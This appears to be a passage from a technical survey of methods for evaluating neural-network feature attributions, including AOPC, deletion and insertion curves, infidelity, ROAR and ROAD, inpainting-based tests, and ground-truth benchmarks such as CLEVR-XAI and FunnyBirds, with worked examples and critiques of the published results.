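Here $g$ overwrites the 9 by 9 square of pixels at $r_k$ with random colours. After $L$ steps, the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) is

$$\mathrm{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{k=0}^{L}\Big[f\big(x^{(0)}\big) - f\big(x^{(k)}\big)\Big]$$

averaged over all the images. Suppose three steps lower the output from 0.9 to 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The drops are 0, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.7, so the AOPC is $1.7/4 = 0.425$. If another attribution ranks the same three squares differently and the outputs are 0.8, 0.7 and 0.2, its AOPC is only 0.25. A higher AOPC is better because it means that the output fell sooner.

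Samek and colleagues ran the test on three sets of 5,040 photographs, overwriting the first 100 squares of each image, or 15.7% of its area. LRP had the highest AOPC on all three sets, and DeconvNet came second. The gradient did worst, and on SUN397, a set of scenes, it did worse than a random order. Samek and colleagues attribute this to the classifier having been trained on a different collection of scenes, so that the gradient was computed in a region where training had not properly shaped the function. All five researchers had helped invent LRP, although they point out that the test does not depend on LRP's conservation rule.

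AOPC depends on the network as well as the attribution method. When Samek and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10, its AOPC rose along with its accuracy. One network's maps may therefore score higher only because the network is more accurate.

The test also uses only the order of the scores. For the "or" function at $(1,1)$, removing either input leaves the output at 1 and removing both lowers it to 0. The AOPC is $(0 + 0 + 1)/3 = 1/3$ in either order, so an attribution that splits the credit equally gets the same result as one that gives it all to $x_1$.

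### Deletion and insertion curves

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, introduced the two versions that image researchers now use most often, together with the masking method of the same name. The deletion test goes as follows:

1. Run the network on the image and record the probability of the predicted class.
2. Set the $N$ highest-scoring pixels that remain to zero.
3. Run the network again, record the probability, and repeat until no pixels remain.
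4. Plot the probability against the fraction of pixels removed, and compute the area under the curve.

A small area under the deletion curve is good because it means that the probability fell quickly. The insertion test starts from a heavily blurred copy of the image and restores the original pixels, highest-scoring first, so a large area is good.

The insertion and deletion tests use different fillings for practical reasons. If insertion started from a plain grey canvas and the first region added happened to be oval, the network might classify it as a balloon. Blurring reduces this problem because it leaves no sharp edges around the inserted region. Petsiuk and colleagues say they also chose blurring because it gave every method a higher score, but that isn't evidence that the scores are more accurate. They rejected blurring for deletion because a good classifier can guess the contents of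 a small blurred patch from its surroundings. They write that deletion aims to fool the classifier as quickly as possible, but a filling chosen for that purpose may fool it no matter which pixels are replaced.

Their results on ImageNet with a ResNet-50 were:

| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion with a sliding window | 0.142 | 0.662 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.123 | 0.677 |
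| LIME | 0.122 | 0.694 |
| RISE | 0.108 | 0.727 |

The deletion scores are close together, and the table has no random-order baseline to show how much the output would drop whichever pixels were removed first. RISE also has an advantage on deletion because it computes its scores by setting pixels to zero, as the test does.

The deletion and insertion tests favour different kinds of map. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) introduces another method that needs only the network's outputs. Using finer grids made its maps sharper and improved the deletion score from 0.097 to 0.090, but worsened the insertion score from 0.402 to 0.340. With a sharp map, the deletion test quickly reaches the few most important pixels. A more spread-out map helps on insertion because useful context is restored along with the object.

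The paper argues that researchers should prefer deletion to insertion because deletion starts close to the original image and insertion starts far from it. However, deletion stays close to the original only for the first few steps, and by the end of the curve the image is entirely blank. The paper's own method also does best on deletion, while RISE does best on insertion.

Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues (2024) found the same conflict when they tried to remove a checkerboard pattern from gradient-based maps. They replaced some of a network's layers with smoother ones trained to imitate them. With DeepLIFT, the insertion score improved by 2.14% on average, but the deletion score became 11.8% worse. They suspect that the original network relied on fewer pixels than the smoothed one. Replacing the layers changed the network as well as the maps, so neither figure measures the effect of the maps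 alone.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Researchers who study language models use a similar pair of tests. *ERASER* (2019) is a benchmark of language tasks in which annotators marked the passages that support each answer. Agreement with these passages measures plausibility, but the benchmark also includes two measures that use only the model. Both apply to a rationale $R$, a set of words that an explanation identifies as important. Taking the $k$ words with the highest scores turns an attribution into a rationale.

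$$\mathrm{comprehensiveness} = s(x) - s(x_{\setminus R}), \qquad \mathrm{sufficiency} = s(x) - s(x_R)$$

Here $s$ is the probability of the predicted class, $x_{\setminus R}$ is the text without the rationale and $x_R$ is the rationale alone. Suppose a model gives a film review a 0.95 probability of being positive. If deleting the word "superb" lowers this to 0.60, its comprehensiveness is 0.35. If "superb" alone gets a probability of 0.90, its sufficiency is 0.05. Higher comprehensiveness and lower sufficiency are better.

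Sufficiency and comprehensiveness are different requirements, as the "or" function shows. At $(1,1)$, take $R$ to be $x_1$ alone. Keeping only $x_1$ leaves the output at 1, so its sufficiency is 0, the ideal value. Removing $x_1$ also leaves the output at 1, so its comprehensiveness is 0, which is poor. For $\min(x_1, x_2)$ both measures equal 1, because $x_1$ is necessary but not sufficient. A low comprehensiveness score can therefore mean that the explanation missed the important words, or that the text contains the same evidence twice.

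### Infidelity

The tests so far use the order of the scores or a selected set of features. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, also use the size of the scores. They treat an attribution $a$ as a prediction of how much the output will change when one subtracts a random perturbation $I$ from the input, and measure the average squared error of that prediction:

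$$\mathrm{infidelity}(a) = \mathbb{E}_I\Big[\big(I^\top a - [f(x) - f(x - I)]\big)^2\Big]$$

Lower is better. The experimenter chooses which perturbations to draw and how often.

For the "or" function at $(1,1)$ with a baseline of zero, there are three ways to remove something. Removing $x_1$ alone means $I = (1,0)$, and the output doesn't change. The same is true for $x_2$. Removing both means $I = (1,1)$, and the output falls by 1. The squared errors are:

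| Attribution | Remove $x_1$ | Remove $x_2$ | Remove both | Average of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, $(0, 0)$ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.333 |
| Integrated Gradients, $(0.5, 0.5)$ | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.167 |
| $(1/3, 1/3)$ | 0.111 | 0.111 | 0.111 | 0.111 |

If the experimenter removes only single features, the gradient has a perfect infidelity of 0 and Integrated Gradients has 0.25. If the experimenter always removes both, the gradient has an infidelity of 1 and Integrated Gradients is perfect. If all three removals are equally likely, the infidelity is

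$$\tfrac{1}{3}\big[a_1^2 + a_2^2 + (a_1 + a_2 - 1)^2\big]$$

Setting the derivatives of the infidelity to zero gives $2a_1 + a_2 = 1$ and $a_1 + 2a_2 = 1$, so the attribution with the lowest infidelity is $(1/3, 1/3)$. It violates completeness, because its scores add up to $2/3$ while the output changes by 1 between the baseline and the input.

The best score also depends on how often both features are removed together. If this happens with probability $q$, and each feature is removed alone with probability $(1 - q)/2$, the best score for each feature is $2q/(1 + 3q)$. This rises from 0 at $q = 0$ to 0.5 at $q = 1$, so an experimenter can choose $q$ to make any score in that range the best one for both features.

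Yeh and colleagues prove the general version of this. Several familiar methods minimise infidelity, each for its own kind of perturbation:

| Perturbation | Attribution with the lowest infidelity |
|---|---|
| Move one feature by a vanishingly small amount | Gradient |
| Set one feature to zero | Occlusion |
| Move all features to the baseline at once | Any complete method |
| Set random groups of features to zero, with KernelSHAP's weights | Shapley values |

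Multiplying the minimising scores in the last three rows by the distance each feature has moved gives the attributions in their usual form. At $(1,1)$ with a baseline of zero, this distance is 1.

As Yeh and colleagues say, the result unifies the methods and offers a way to design new ones. It also means that low infidelity is not very informative unless the perturbation matches the user's question. For photographs, they remove square patches rather than single pixels, because a pixel's neighbours contain nearly the same information. The attribution they designed to minimise this version of infidelity scored 0.04 on ImageNet, compared with 0.15 for Guided Backpropagation, 0.24 for Integrated Gradients and 0.25 for the gradient. They acknowledge that the design guaranteed the new attribution the lowest score. Guided Backpropagation's score is more surprising, since its maps barely respond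 to the upper layers that choose the class, and it shows that low infidelity for the predicted class does not rule out this fault.

They also checked whether infidelity agrees with what people learn from an attribution map. They trained two networks on pictures with an animal in one half and a caption in the other. One network relied on the animal and the other on the caption, and 16 people used the attributions to judge which was which. The participants were right 88% of the time with the attribution that minimised infidelity, 53% with Integrated Gradients and 47% with the gradient. But the perturbation in this experiment removed exactly one half of the picture or the other, so the attribution that minimised infidelity was in effect tailored to the question the participants had to answer.

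The intended use of an explanation sometimes gives a reason to choose one perturbation over another. American lenders who refuse credit must state their principal reasons, and Shanklin and colleagues examine a procedure that researchers at Wells Fargo proposed for selecting those reasons. The procedure replaces groups of the applicant's features, such as everything about credit history, with those of an approved reference applicant. The comparison has a clear meaning here, although a mixture of two applicants' features may not resemble any real applicant. Shanklin and colleagues also prove that infidelity, comprehensiveness and sufficiency can rank the same explanations in opposite orders, a kind of conflict discussed in a later section.

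### Why the output may fall for the wrong reason

All these tests give the network inputs unlike its training data, such as a photograph with a grey hole in it or a film review cut down to the word "superb". Because these inputs are out of distribution, the output may fall either because the removed features mattered or because the input was unusual.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large the second effect can be. Their ResNet-50 classified 76.68% of ImageNet photographs correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each image with the average colour, accuracy fell to 0.5%. New networks trained on images altered the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed to classify the photographs therefore remained, but the original network could not use it.

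Comparing each attribution with a random order, as Samek and colleagues did, only partly corrects for the disturbance caused by the mask itself, because masks of the same size can disturb the network by different amounts. A thousand scattered grey dots add edges all over a photograph, while one grey rectangle of the same total area adds only four. An attribution method that produces scattered maps could therefore score better because its masks disturb the network more per pixel.

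### Retraining after each removal

Hooker and colleagues proposed to solve the problem by retraining. Their test, ROAR (short for "remove and retrain"), has four steps:

1. Compute an attribution for every image in the training and test sets.
2. In each image, replace the highest-scoring 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the pixels with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images.
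4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images.

The new network was trained on images with grey pixels, so the grey pixels themselves should no longer lower its accuracy. If its accuracy is still low, the removed pixels must have contained information that the network could not get from the rest of the image. Hooker and colleagues made 540 altered datasets from three collections of photographs and trained five networks on each, to allow for chance differences between training runs. The study therefore required about 2,700 networks, more than most researchers have the resources to train.

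The gradient, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation all did worse than a random order, on all three datasets and at every level of removal. They also did no better than a Sobel filter, a simple edge detector. SmoothGrad, which averaged 15 noisy gradient maps in this study, did not help. SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the scores before averaging them, and VarGrad, which takes their variance, both did far better than random.

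Part of the difference comes from the signs of the scores. If a pixel's score is 2 on one noisy copy of the image and −2 on another, SmoothGrad gives it 0, while SmoothGrad-Squared gives it 4. A strongly negative score also puts a pixel last in the removal order, although the network may be very sensitive to it. Squaring the scores of a single map corrects the order, which lifted the basic methods slightly above random. But this explains only a small part of the gain, and Hooker and colleagues leave the rest as an open question. They mention as a clue that the two successful methods tended to remove whole objects, while the others removed scattered pixels.

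### The retrained network is a different network

A weakness of ROAR is that it measures accuracy on a different network from the one the attributions describe. *GANMEX* (2020), a paper on explaining why a network chose one class over another, uses ROAR but describes it as more of an indicator of the key features in a dataset than of what a particular model does.

Hooker and colleagues defend retraining the model after removing features, using an artificial dataset in which only four of 16 features carry information about the label. They removed the 12 uninformative features first, which is the worst possible order. A linear model lost accuracy quickly without retraining, but when retrained it lost none until all 12 were gone. They conclude that the test without retraining had wrongly given a good score to a bad ranking.

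But that test may have been right about the model. All 16 features in this dataset share a large random disturbance, and a linear model can use the 12 uninformative features to cancel it. Three features are enough to show the effect:

$$x_1 = z + \eta, \qquad x_2 = 2z + \eta, \qquad x_3 = \eta$$

where $z$ determines the label and $\eta$ is noise. A model that computes $x_1 - x_3$ recovers $z$ exactly. It depends on $x_3$, although $x_3$ by itself contains no information about the label. If an experimenter sets $x_3$ to zero, the noise returns and the model makes mistakes. After retraining, a new model can compute $x_2 - x_1$, which also equals $z$, and nothing is lost. ROAR would count $x_3$ as unimportant, and this would be true of the data but false of the original model.

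Redundant features cause the same problem in photographs. If either of a dog's ears is enough to identify the breed, a retrained network can use whichever one remains. Hooker and colleagues recognize this and recommend looking for a sharp fall in accuracy at higher levels of removal, once every copy of the information is gone. Such a fall would show that the redundant features matter as a group, but not which of them the original network used.

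### Blurred maps do better

*Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) applied ROAR to the small photographs of CIFAR-10. For Integrated Gradients, Guided Backpropagation and DeepSHAP (a fast approximation to Shapley values based on DeepLIFT), accuracy did not fall until 70% of the pixels were removed. Grad-CAM did well, slightly better than the paper's own method. The researchers suspected that Grad-CAM benefited from its smooth maps. When they smoothed their own maps, their method did about as well as Grad-CAM.

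Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, explain why this is awkward. Smoothing a finished map uses neither the network nor the data. By a theorem called the data processing inequality, it cannot add information about the network:

$$\mathcal{I}\big(f;\, T(a)\big) \le \mathcal{I}(f;\, a)$$

Here $\mathcal{I}$ is the mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, and $T$ is the smoothing. Yet Song and colleagues found that this kind of processing often improves ROAR scores. On CIFAR-10 and two other image datasets, blurrier maps consistently scored better.

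The likely reason is that neighbouring pixels resemble each other. If a map highlights every second pixel of a dog's face in a checkerboard pattern, removing those pixels leaves each gap with four intact neighbours, and a retrained network can easily fill in the face. If a smoother map highlights the same number of pixels in one block, removing them erases half the face. The smoother map therefore scores better, even if both maps point to the face equally well.

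Song and colleagues show that a higher ROAR score is not, by itself, evidence that a map contains more information about the network. This weakens the case against the gradient and Integrated Gradients in particular, because their speckled maps would do poorly on ROAR even if every score were correct. The inequality does not prove that the smoothed map is a worse explanation, however. A map may contain a lot of information in a form that is hard to use, and smoothing could remove noise that hid the important region from a human reader.

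### Masks that reveal the class

Rong and colleagues (2022) found that ROAR can also fail because the shape of the removed region can reveal the class. Suppose a network has to tell circles from squares, and an attribution method highlights each shape exactly. ROAR replaces the circles with grey circles and the squares with grey squares. The retrained network can classify the images from these outlines alone, so its accuracy stays at 100%, and the perfect attribution gets the worst possible score. This might help explain how maps that trace the edges of objects could do worse than random ones.

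An alternative, ROAD, makes the removed pixels harder to detect by replacing each one with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise, so that the filled area has no sharp boundary and is not too smooth. Because the result looks more like an ordinary photograph, ROAD does not retrain the network. This saves nearly all the computation, and the test applies to the original network.

A drawback of interpolation is that it makes the test treat scattered and compact maps very differently. Averaging the neighbours nearly restores the original image when the missing pixels are scattered, but leaves an unnatural, smooth smear when a whole object is missing. Song and colleagues found that blurry maps have an advantage under ROAD as well.

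### Training the network to expect gaps

A compromise is to adapt the network to missing features once, before any testing. F-Fidelity does this by fine-tuning the network on images with random parts masked. Because these masks do not depend on any attribution, the network cannot learn to infer the class from their shape, and the same fine-tuned network can be used to test every attribution method. During testing, F-Fidelity removes only a random portion of the features that an attribution selects, to keep the missing parts similar to those in fine-tuning.

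Random masks still differ from the ones that attributions produce. If a random mask hides each patch of an image with a probability of one half, it will hide all of a ten-patch object in only about one image in a thousand. Fine-tuning would therefore include few examples of the most important case, in which hiding the patches selected by a good attribution removes the whole object. Hiding only some of those patches avoids that case but also makes the test less severe.

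Hesse and colleagues (2024) train the network so that an image with one part missing is in-distribution. They then delete only single parts and compare the effect on the output with the attribution's scores. This in-domain deletion score does not use the heavily damaged images at the far end of a deletion curve.

Single deletions cannot detect redundancy. For the "or" function at $(1,1)$, a test based on them would rate the occlusion scores $(0,0)$ above the Integrated Gradients scores $(0.5, 0.5)$. That ranking is appropriate for measuring the effect of removing one part, but it does not determine how to share credit between parts that can replace each other.

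Both approaches also change the network. A classifier trained on images with missing parts may learn several clues for each class, since any one of them could be absent, while the original may have relied on a single clue. Results for the adapted network therefore may not apply to the original, even if the two have the same accuracy on complete photographs.

### Painting in another object

In *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (April 2025), Cohen, Chefer and Wolf tested how well the common fillings work without retraining. They altered random pixels in photographs, and the networks often changed their predictions even though the photographs remained easy to recognise. The networks labelled some of the altered photographs "jigsaw puzzle" or "fountain", regardless of what they showed.

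They then compared real attribution methods with random maps. If a removal test works, the real methods should clearly beat the random maps. With deletion, the real methods often did not do so on any of the four networks, and filling with the average colour failed on all three convolutional networks. Blurring was problematic on one of them, an AlexNet trained to tell cats from dogs.

Their alternative is to replace the highest-scoring region with something realistic. Suppose a network's top prediction for a photograph is "tabby cat" and its second is "lynx". The test works like this:

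1. Average the attribution over patches of 16 by 16 pixels, and select the top 10% to 50% of patches.
2. Ask Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from text, to repaint those patches with the prompt "lynx".
3. Give 0 if the network's new prediction is anything other than "lynx".
4. If it is "lynx", compute a score $w$ between 0 and 1 that checks whether the repainting caused the change.

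The last step uses the attribution method again, this time to explain "lynx". Let $M$ be the repainted patches, $T$ the top patches for "lynx" in the original photograph and $T'$ the top patches for "lynx" in the repainted one. Then

$$w = \frac{|T' \cap (T \cup M)|}{|T'|}$$

If $T'$ contains 20 patches, of which 15 were repainted and another 2 were already in $T$, the score is $17/20 = 0.85$.

To compare the tests, Cohen and colleagues rescaled each one's results to a common range and measured the distance between the average attribution method and the random maps:

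| Filling | ResNet-50 | VGG | AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| Blurring | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| Average colour | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Repainting | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.69 |

On a vision transformer, repainting the removed parts of an image worked about as well as blurring them or filling them with the average colour. Cohen and colleagues think this suggests that transformers handle unusual inputs better.

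The finding about the older tests is useful, because a test that cannot reject random maps is no basis for ranking real ones. The case for the new test is less complete. The distance in the table is an absolute value, so a test that scored random maps far above real ones would also do well on it. The paper's curves show the real methods ahead of random maps, but this is a minimal requirement and does not mean that the test ranks the real methods correctly.

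The new test changed that order considerably. On the convolutional networks, the older tests ranked SmoothGrad first, whereas the new one ranks Grad-CAM or FullGrad highest. FullGrad is a method that also counts the contributions of a network's bias terms. Cohen and colleagues argue that SmoothGrad's scattered maps had benefited from how unnatural the altered images looked, and their examples are consistent with this. But Stable Diffusion also has difficulty repainting small, separate areas, so they average the scores over patches. For example, it can paint a convincing lynx into one large region much more easily than into 20 scattered squares. The new test may therefore have replaced a bias towards scattered maps with a bias towards compact ones, which would also lower the scores of random maps, since they are as scattered as maps can be.

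Cohen and colleagues also showed 22 people pairs of maps for which the new test and an older one disagreed about the best method. Most people preferred the map from the method that the new test rated higher. Cohen and colleagues take this as evidence of both faithfulness and plausibility, but the participants were asked to pick the map that best matched the image and the prediction. They could not know what the network had used, so their answers are evidence only of plausibility.

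The test is also slow, and it works only for classes that Stable Diffusion can paint recognisably, which was 661 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes for ResNet-50. Like other removal tests, it evaluates only the map for the network's top prediction. The score $w$ involves a second class, but it does not penalise a method for giving both classes the same map. If a method outlined the cat for both "tabby cat" and "lynx", it would also outline the lynx painted in the cat's place, and $w$ would be close to 1.

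## Tests in which the right answer is known

A removal test can show that the output changed without showing why. Experimenters can instead control what information a network receives or what it can learn, so that they know at least part of the correct attribution before computing any scores. The simplest tests skip this control and assume that the network uses the object named in the label.

### Pointing at the object

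In the pointing game, a map scores a hit if its highest-scoring pixel lies inside the object. Other tests keep every pixel whose score exceeds some threshold and compare the result with a box or outline that a person has drawn. The usual measure is intersection over union:

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{|A \cap G|}{|A \cup G|}$$

where $A$ is the set of pixels kept and $G$ is the set inside the outline.

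Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, point out faults in both measures. A method that always points at the centre of the picture does well in the pointing game, because the object is often there. A map gets a higher IoU for covering the whole object, even if the network used only part of it. If a dog fills 100 pixels and the network recognises it by a 20-pixel ear, a map that marks exactly the ear has an IoU of 0.2. Both measures also have the weakness of the box test described earlier, since the network may rely on the object's surroundings. Some classifiers, for example, have labelled an empty green hillside "herd of sheep". These tests therefore measure plausibility unless there is separate evidence that the network uses the object.

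The threshold is another arbitrary choice. In September 2025, Aksoy (2025), in *Systematic Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, compared seven methods on 500 photographs of skin lesions, using a ResNet-18 trained to recognise melanoma. These are the IoU values for five of them (XRAI is a version of Integrated Gradients that scores whole regions):

| Method | Threshold 0.3 | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.7 |
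|---|---|---|---|
| XRAI | 0.278 | 0.233 | 0.148 |
| Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad | 0.198 | 0.110 | 0.054 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.186 | 0.127 | 0.067 |
| LIME | 0.157 | 0.157 | 0.157 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.090 | 0.042 | 0.020 |

LIME moves from fourth place to first as the threshold rises, because its score stays the same while the others fall. The paper's claim that the threshold can alter rankings by over 200 percentage points is misleading. That figure describes how far the IoU of Integrated Gradients at one threshold differs from its score over all thresholds, and Integrated Gradients came last at all three thresholds in the table.

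To avoid choosing a single threshold, Aksoy uses the area under the IoU curve between thresholds of 0.05 and 0.95. This area cannot exceed 0.9, so it is not directly comparable with an ordinary IoU. LIME's area is 10% below its IoU for this reason alone. The measure still compares each map with the outline of the lesion. The network found only 60% of the melanomas in the test set, so the outline may be a poor guide to what it had learned to use.

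### Grids and disconnected networks

Combining several photographs into one image is one way to get a better answer key. In the grid pointing game, four photographs of different classes form a two-by-two grid, and the experimenter computes an attribution map for the class of one of them. The score is the share of positive attribution that falls in that photograph's quarter, so a map with evenly spread attribution scores 0.25.

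In *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022) used only photographs that the network classified with at least 99% confidence when each was shown alone. Even so, in one of their grids, a dog in the bottom right corner influenced the logit for a different breed in the top left. A map that highlighted both dogs would have been faithful but lost points.

They solved this by changing the network. In their DiFull test, each photograph passes through the convolutional layers separately and has its own classifier, so the output being explained depends on only one of the four photographs. Any score outside that photograph's quarter is therefore wrong, whatever the network has learned. They also placed photographs of the same class in two opposite corners to catch methods that highlight every example of a class. They tested 11 methods on VGG11 and ResNet-18, computing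 2,000 maps per method for each test.

The gradient, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation were nearly perfect on the disconnected network. This is weak evidence for these methods, because no backward signal can reach a disconnected pixel. Guided Backpropagation passes even though it ignores much of what determines the class. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that the test cannot show whether a method divides the scores correctly within the right quarter.

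Grad-CAM wrongly gave credit to both copies of the repeated class because it averages gradients across positions. Suppose an activation map has the value 1 at both copies of a dog, while its gradient is 1 at the connected copy and 0 at the other. The average gradient is 0.5, so both copies get a score of 0.5. Multiplying each activation by its own gradient would give scores of 1 and 0. Layer-CAM, a related method that does not average the gradients, avoided the error. RISE did poorly because its random masks often reveal irrelevant pixels together with relevant ones, and both then receive the same credit.

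On the ordinary grid, where the photographs are connected, the ranking of the methods changed. When Rao and colleagues applied the gradient methods to the pixels, the methods placed positive scores almost as often outside the correct quarter as inside it. Integrated Gradients and gradient times input did about as well as Grad-CAM when applied to the last convolutional layer. Some of Grad-CAM's apparent advantage therefore comes from explaining only the last few layers, which is an easier task.

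Blurring the finished maps also helped. On VGG11, heavily blurred pixel-level Integrated Gradients maps did better than Grad-CAM. Blurring improved ROAR scores too, probably by exploiting the similarity between neighbouring pixels, but here it lets positive and negative evidence cancel wherever the total is near zero. Suppose two pixels in the correct quarter score 3 and −1, and two in another quarter score 2 and −2. The correct quarter has 3 of the 5 points of positive attribution, or 60%. Averaging each pair gives 1 and 1 in the correct quarter and 0 and 0 in the other, so the correct quarter's share rises to 100%. Blurring did not help gradient times input on ResNet-18, or on VGG11 with batch normalisation (a layer that rescales and centres the signals). Rao and colleagues think this layer scrambles the signs of the contributions.

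### Questions about coloured shapes

Arras and colleagues kept the network intact and changed the task. Their benchmark, CLEVR-XAI, uses computer-generated pictures of 3 to 10 objects on a plain grey surface. The network receives a picture and a question, such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?" Only one object contains the answer, and which object that is depends on the question, so a method cannot succeed by highlighting whatever stands out.

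The benchmark has 39,761 of these simple questions about 10,000 pictures. The network, a type called a Relation Network, answered 98.2% of them correctly. The experimenters then measured the share of the attribution that fell on the right object (mass accuracy). They also took as many of the highest-scoring pixels as the object contains and measured how many of those lay on it (rank accuracy). These are the averages for questions that the network answered correctly:

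| Method | Mass accuracy | Rank accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LRP, mainly the z-plus rule | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.71 | 0.53 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| Gradient | 0.49 | 0.34 |
| Gradient times input | 0.43 | 0.31 |
| DeconvNet | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.17 |

Arras and colleagues checked that the network uses the object by looking separately at questions about colour. Only the object itself shows its colour, so a network that answers these questions correctly must use it. The scores barely changed, with mass accuracy at 0.87 for LRP and 0.70 for Integrated Gradients. But the network may also use other objects, such as when it has to tell which of two spheres is the tiny one, so some attribution outside the object could be correct. The similar scores on other questions are weaker evidence that the network uses the object,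 because they come from the attribution methods being tested.

It is less clear which objects an attribution should highlight for the benchmark's 100,000 complex questions, such as how many objects are the same size as a given sphere. Arras and colleagues made three masks for each question, ranging from a narrow one with only the uniquely identified objects to a broad one with every object involved in any step of the reasoning. LRP's mass accuracy ranged from 0.82 to 0.91 depending on the mask, but the methods' ranking changed little.

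The scores also depend on settings chosen using the known answers. Arras and colleagues tried several variants of each method and ten ways of combining the colour channels, then reported the best result on the same questions. Integrated Gradients scored 0.27 with a black baseline and 0.71 with the average colour of the training pictures, a shade of grey. The background of the pictures is also grey, so it hardly differs from this second baseline and almost automatically receives attributions near zero. Ordinary photographs have varied backgrounds, so no single baseline colour would have the same effect.

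Object size also affects accuracy. On objects of more than 1,000 pixels, the gradient's mass accuracy rose from 0.49 to 0.82 and Grad-CAM's from 0.09 to 0.29. Grad-CAM's rank accuracy rose from 0.17 to 0.55, so much of its poor result seems to come from its coarse maps.

Arras and colleagues present their results as contradicting the randomisation tests, in which Guided Backpropagation failed and the gradient passed. They also doubt that the collapse of the z-plus rule matters in a network of 12 layers. But both sets of results can be right. The question enters their network after the convolutional layers and affects which of the later neurons are active. Guided Backpropagation and the z-plus rule both depend on those activations, so their maps can follow the question even if they ignore which answer the user wants explained. This benchmark could not reveal that fault, because the evidence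 for "metal" and the evidence against "rubber" lie on the same object. (Samek is also one of the inventors of LRP, which came first.)

### Birds with removable parts

Another benchmark, *FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023), does test whether a map follows the class. It contains 50 species of cartoon bird, each with its own combination of beak, wings, feet, eyes and tail. Because the birds are computer models, the experimenters can draw the same bird without its beak and measure how far the logit falls. They removed random parts from half of the training images so that a bird without a beak is not an unusual input for the network.

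Several checks support the claim that the networks use the parts. The standard networks classified 98% to 100% of the test images correctly, and removing objects from the background almost never lowered the logit by 5% or more. When Hesse and colleagues removed all five parts, classification was no better than guessing.

The paper tests 24 combinations of network and explanation method. One test ranks the bird's five parts by their scores and compares this order with how much the logit drops when each part is removed. The paper rescales the rank correlation so that 0.5 means no relationship, which makes the results look better than they are. The table below undoes the rescaling. Another test picks two species that each share two different parts with the bird in the image. It checks whether each species' map gives higher scores to the two parts that species shares with the bird than the other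 species' map does. Guessing would score 0.5.

| Method | Rank correlation: VGG16 | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | Class test: VGG16 | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.93 | 0.78 | 0.48 |
| RISE | 0.46 | 0.12 | 0.58 | 0.83 | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| Gradient times input | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.67 |

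Integrated Gradients usually gives attributions that match the class, but it ranks the parts poorly. Grad-CAM does well on VGG16 but scores at chance level on the class test with the vision transformer. Hesse and colleagues conclude that every method they examined is weak at ranking.

Part of this weakness may come from the importance scores used as the right answers. Only 50 of the 2,592 possible combinations of parts exist as species, so a network can often identify a bird without seeing every part. If either the tail or the wings would be enough, removing one of them hardly changes the logit, as with the "or" function. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that their scores assume a simplified model that treats each part separately. Another of their tests handles redundancy better because it accepts any set of parts sufficient to identify the species.

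The overall scores also need careful reading. LIME averages about 0.3 on every network, far below the other methods, only because the paper treats its maps as binary masks and enters zeros for the two tests that need graded scores. LIME scores between 0.86 and 0.91 on the remaining tests. The paper also says that whether RISE outscores gradient times input depends on the network. RISE leads by 0.78 to 0.69 on VGG16 but trails by 0.62 to 0.64 on ResNet-50, and the ResNet-50 gap is within the range of up to 0.039 by which repeating the training can change such averages.

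### When only a planted feature predicts the label

All these networks could use several clues. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) left only one useful clue. They took photographs of two bird species and gave each photograph a new label at random, so that the bird no longer predicted the label. They then added an artefact, such as a watermark or a blurred patch, to every photograph with a positive label. A network that does not use the artefact will be right only half the time on average.

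The check on the network is simple arithmetic. The test set for each pair of species had 200 photographs, and the probability of guessing at least 190 of them correctly is below one in $10^{40}$. Of 100 networks, about 70 exceeded 95% accuracy, so these must have used the artefact. Zhou and colleagues then measured the share of the attribution inside the region $F$ where the artefact can appear:

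$$\mathrm{Attr\%}(F) = \frac{\sum_{i \in F} |a_i|}{\sum_{i=1}^{d} |a_i|}$$

They use the same region for photographs without the artefact, because the network predicts the negative label from the artefact's absence. The share should be close to 100% for both labels.

None of the five methods (the gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP) achieved this consistently. SHAP did best, averaging 69% for regions that covered 40% of the image, compared with the 40% expected from random scores. The methods often found a watermark more easily than the absence of one. As a network's accuracy rose during training, its reliance on the artefact must have risen too, but only SHAP with a watermark showed a clear and consistent increase.

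A low share doesn't always mean that a viewer would miss the artefact. If a watermark covers 1% of the image and its pixels score 50 each, while every other pixel scores 1, the watermark's share is only $50/(50 + 99) \approx 34\%$, even though it is by far the brightest thing on the map.

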